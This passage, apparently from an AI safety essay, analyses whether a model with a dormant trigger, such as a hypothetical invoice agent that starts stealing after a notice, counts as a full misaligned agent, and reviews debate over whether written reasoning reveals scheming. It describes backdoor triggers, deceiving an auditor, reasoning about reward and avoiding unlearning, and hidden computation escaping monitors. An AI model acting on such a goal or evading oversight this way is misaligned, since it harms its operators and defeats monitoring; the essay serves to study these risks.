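A trigger would remove much of this reassurance. A model with an aligned policy and a trigger would be benign in both its quick answers and its slow reasoning before the notice, and malicious in both afterwards. Its personality would change with the situation, not with how long it thinks, so Roger's correlation could hold perfectly both before and after the notice. If every malicious model waited for a trigger that the developers had never shown it, *r* would be 100%, and good behaviour would leave the chance at 10%.

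Because the same weights produce the agent's behaviour before and after the notice, the two should still be similar unless something in training separates them. This gives some protection against unintended triggers, but the evidence on how much is mixed. GPT-4o learned the code template as a trigger although nobody had planted one, but it needed bad examples to learn it, and later harmless training weakened the effect.

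The correlation could also make a theft clumsier, because a competent theft requires the change of goal to affect both the agent's planning and its quick replies. If its planning turned malicious after the notice but its quick replies stayed honest out of habit, the agent might write an elaborate plan to deceive the auditor and then answer a simple question truthfully.

### Objections to Roger's evidence

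Roger starts from the premise that R1's written reasoning contained no traces of scheming during ordinary training. The main objection in the comments comes from someone who writes as an author of a study of training against scheming. In that study, a version of an OpenAI model from late in its reinforcement learning reasoned explicitly and at great length about how its answers would earn reward, and its awareness of its situation had increased sharply during training.

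Roger replied that these examples came from test situations that encourage models to break rules, and he added the words "in regular training environments" to his post. The commenter answered that in some of the tests, the model had no assigned role or goal. In one, the model merely found a document saying that if it performed too well, the developers would not release it and would make it unlearn some of what it knew. Roger accepted that results like this were among the strongest evidence for scheming, though he did not change his view much.

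The two also interpret R1's good behaviour differently. The commenter thinks that R1 does not scheme because it has no hidden, misaligned goals, and that it lacks them because developers have not yet trained models often enough on long tasks. If so, the reassurance from R1's behaviour could disappear as training changes. Later posts by Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fit the commenter's view. They describe a frontier model that began to reason about its training process while being trained, and a small test in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

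A model can care about reward without having a hidden goal. It may constantly reason about how people will score it and still have no goal beyond a good score. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face attack most often said they were trying to understand the scorer. Such a model could cause serious trouble, but the trouble would show up during training, whereas the invoice agent's goal would not.

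The commenters and Roger also disagree about how much written reasoning reveals. The same commenter argues that models' reasoning becomes harder to understand as reinforcement learning continues, and he would bet that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not follow some of it. Roger expects that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would miss borderline cases but catch a model that was clearly sabotaging research. Another commenter compares the words a model writes to the frosting on a cake, and the unwritten computation that produces them to the cake itself. Roger agrees that this computation need not be human-like, but he argues that a plan powerful enough to worry about would take more steps than the model can do without writing them down.

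That reply is fairly strong against a constant schemer, whose planning would eventually have to appear in its writing. It does little against a dormant goal, because an agent that does not think about theft until the notice arrives will have honest written reasoning before then, and even easily readable reasoning would not reveal the goal.

### What would make it a full agent

*Full agent* is a matter of degree on most of these views, but four properties make the description more or less accurate.

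**Choice of means**, which the devaluation and blocked-payment tests would reveal, matters most for telling a goal from a script.

**Breadth** is how many situations the goal covers. An agent that stole only through one kind of invoice at one bank would have a very narrow goal, even if it was clever about that invoice. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes the main worry about scheming as future models that pursue really coherent goals across contexts. Current models did not really do this, it adds, so its tests looked for single covert actions instead. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023, also examines whether models plan deceptively and consistently inside their networks, and opens by complaining that the arguments for deceptive alignment are flimsy. A single false payment would be weak evidence of a goal this broad.

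**Persistence** helps to show that the goal existed before the trigger. If copies of the agent pursue the same end in different companies, resume it after an interruption and keep it through further training, they probably share something stored in the model. Suppose a manager writes an hour later that the notice was a mistake and the finance director is staying. If the agent continues the theft anyway, its goal no longer depends on the trigger, but if it stops at once, it may only have been reacting to the notice.

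**Influence before the trigger** separates a dormant goal from constant scheming. A goal that already affected the agent's work might lead it to learn which checks the bank uses, leave useful gaps in the records or avoid training that could change the goal. A dormant goal cannot lead the agent to do any of this, or to look for a better moment to defect than the notice. If ordinary training happens to weaken the goal, the agent will not resist.

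An invoice agent could have the first three properties without the fourth. Before the notice, it would already have a misaligned goal and the skills needed to pursue it. But those would be the same skills it used every day for the company, and nothing in it would be working towards the theft yet. It would be fair to call the model a "full misaligned agent" only after the notice.
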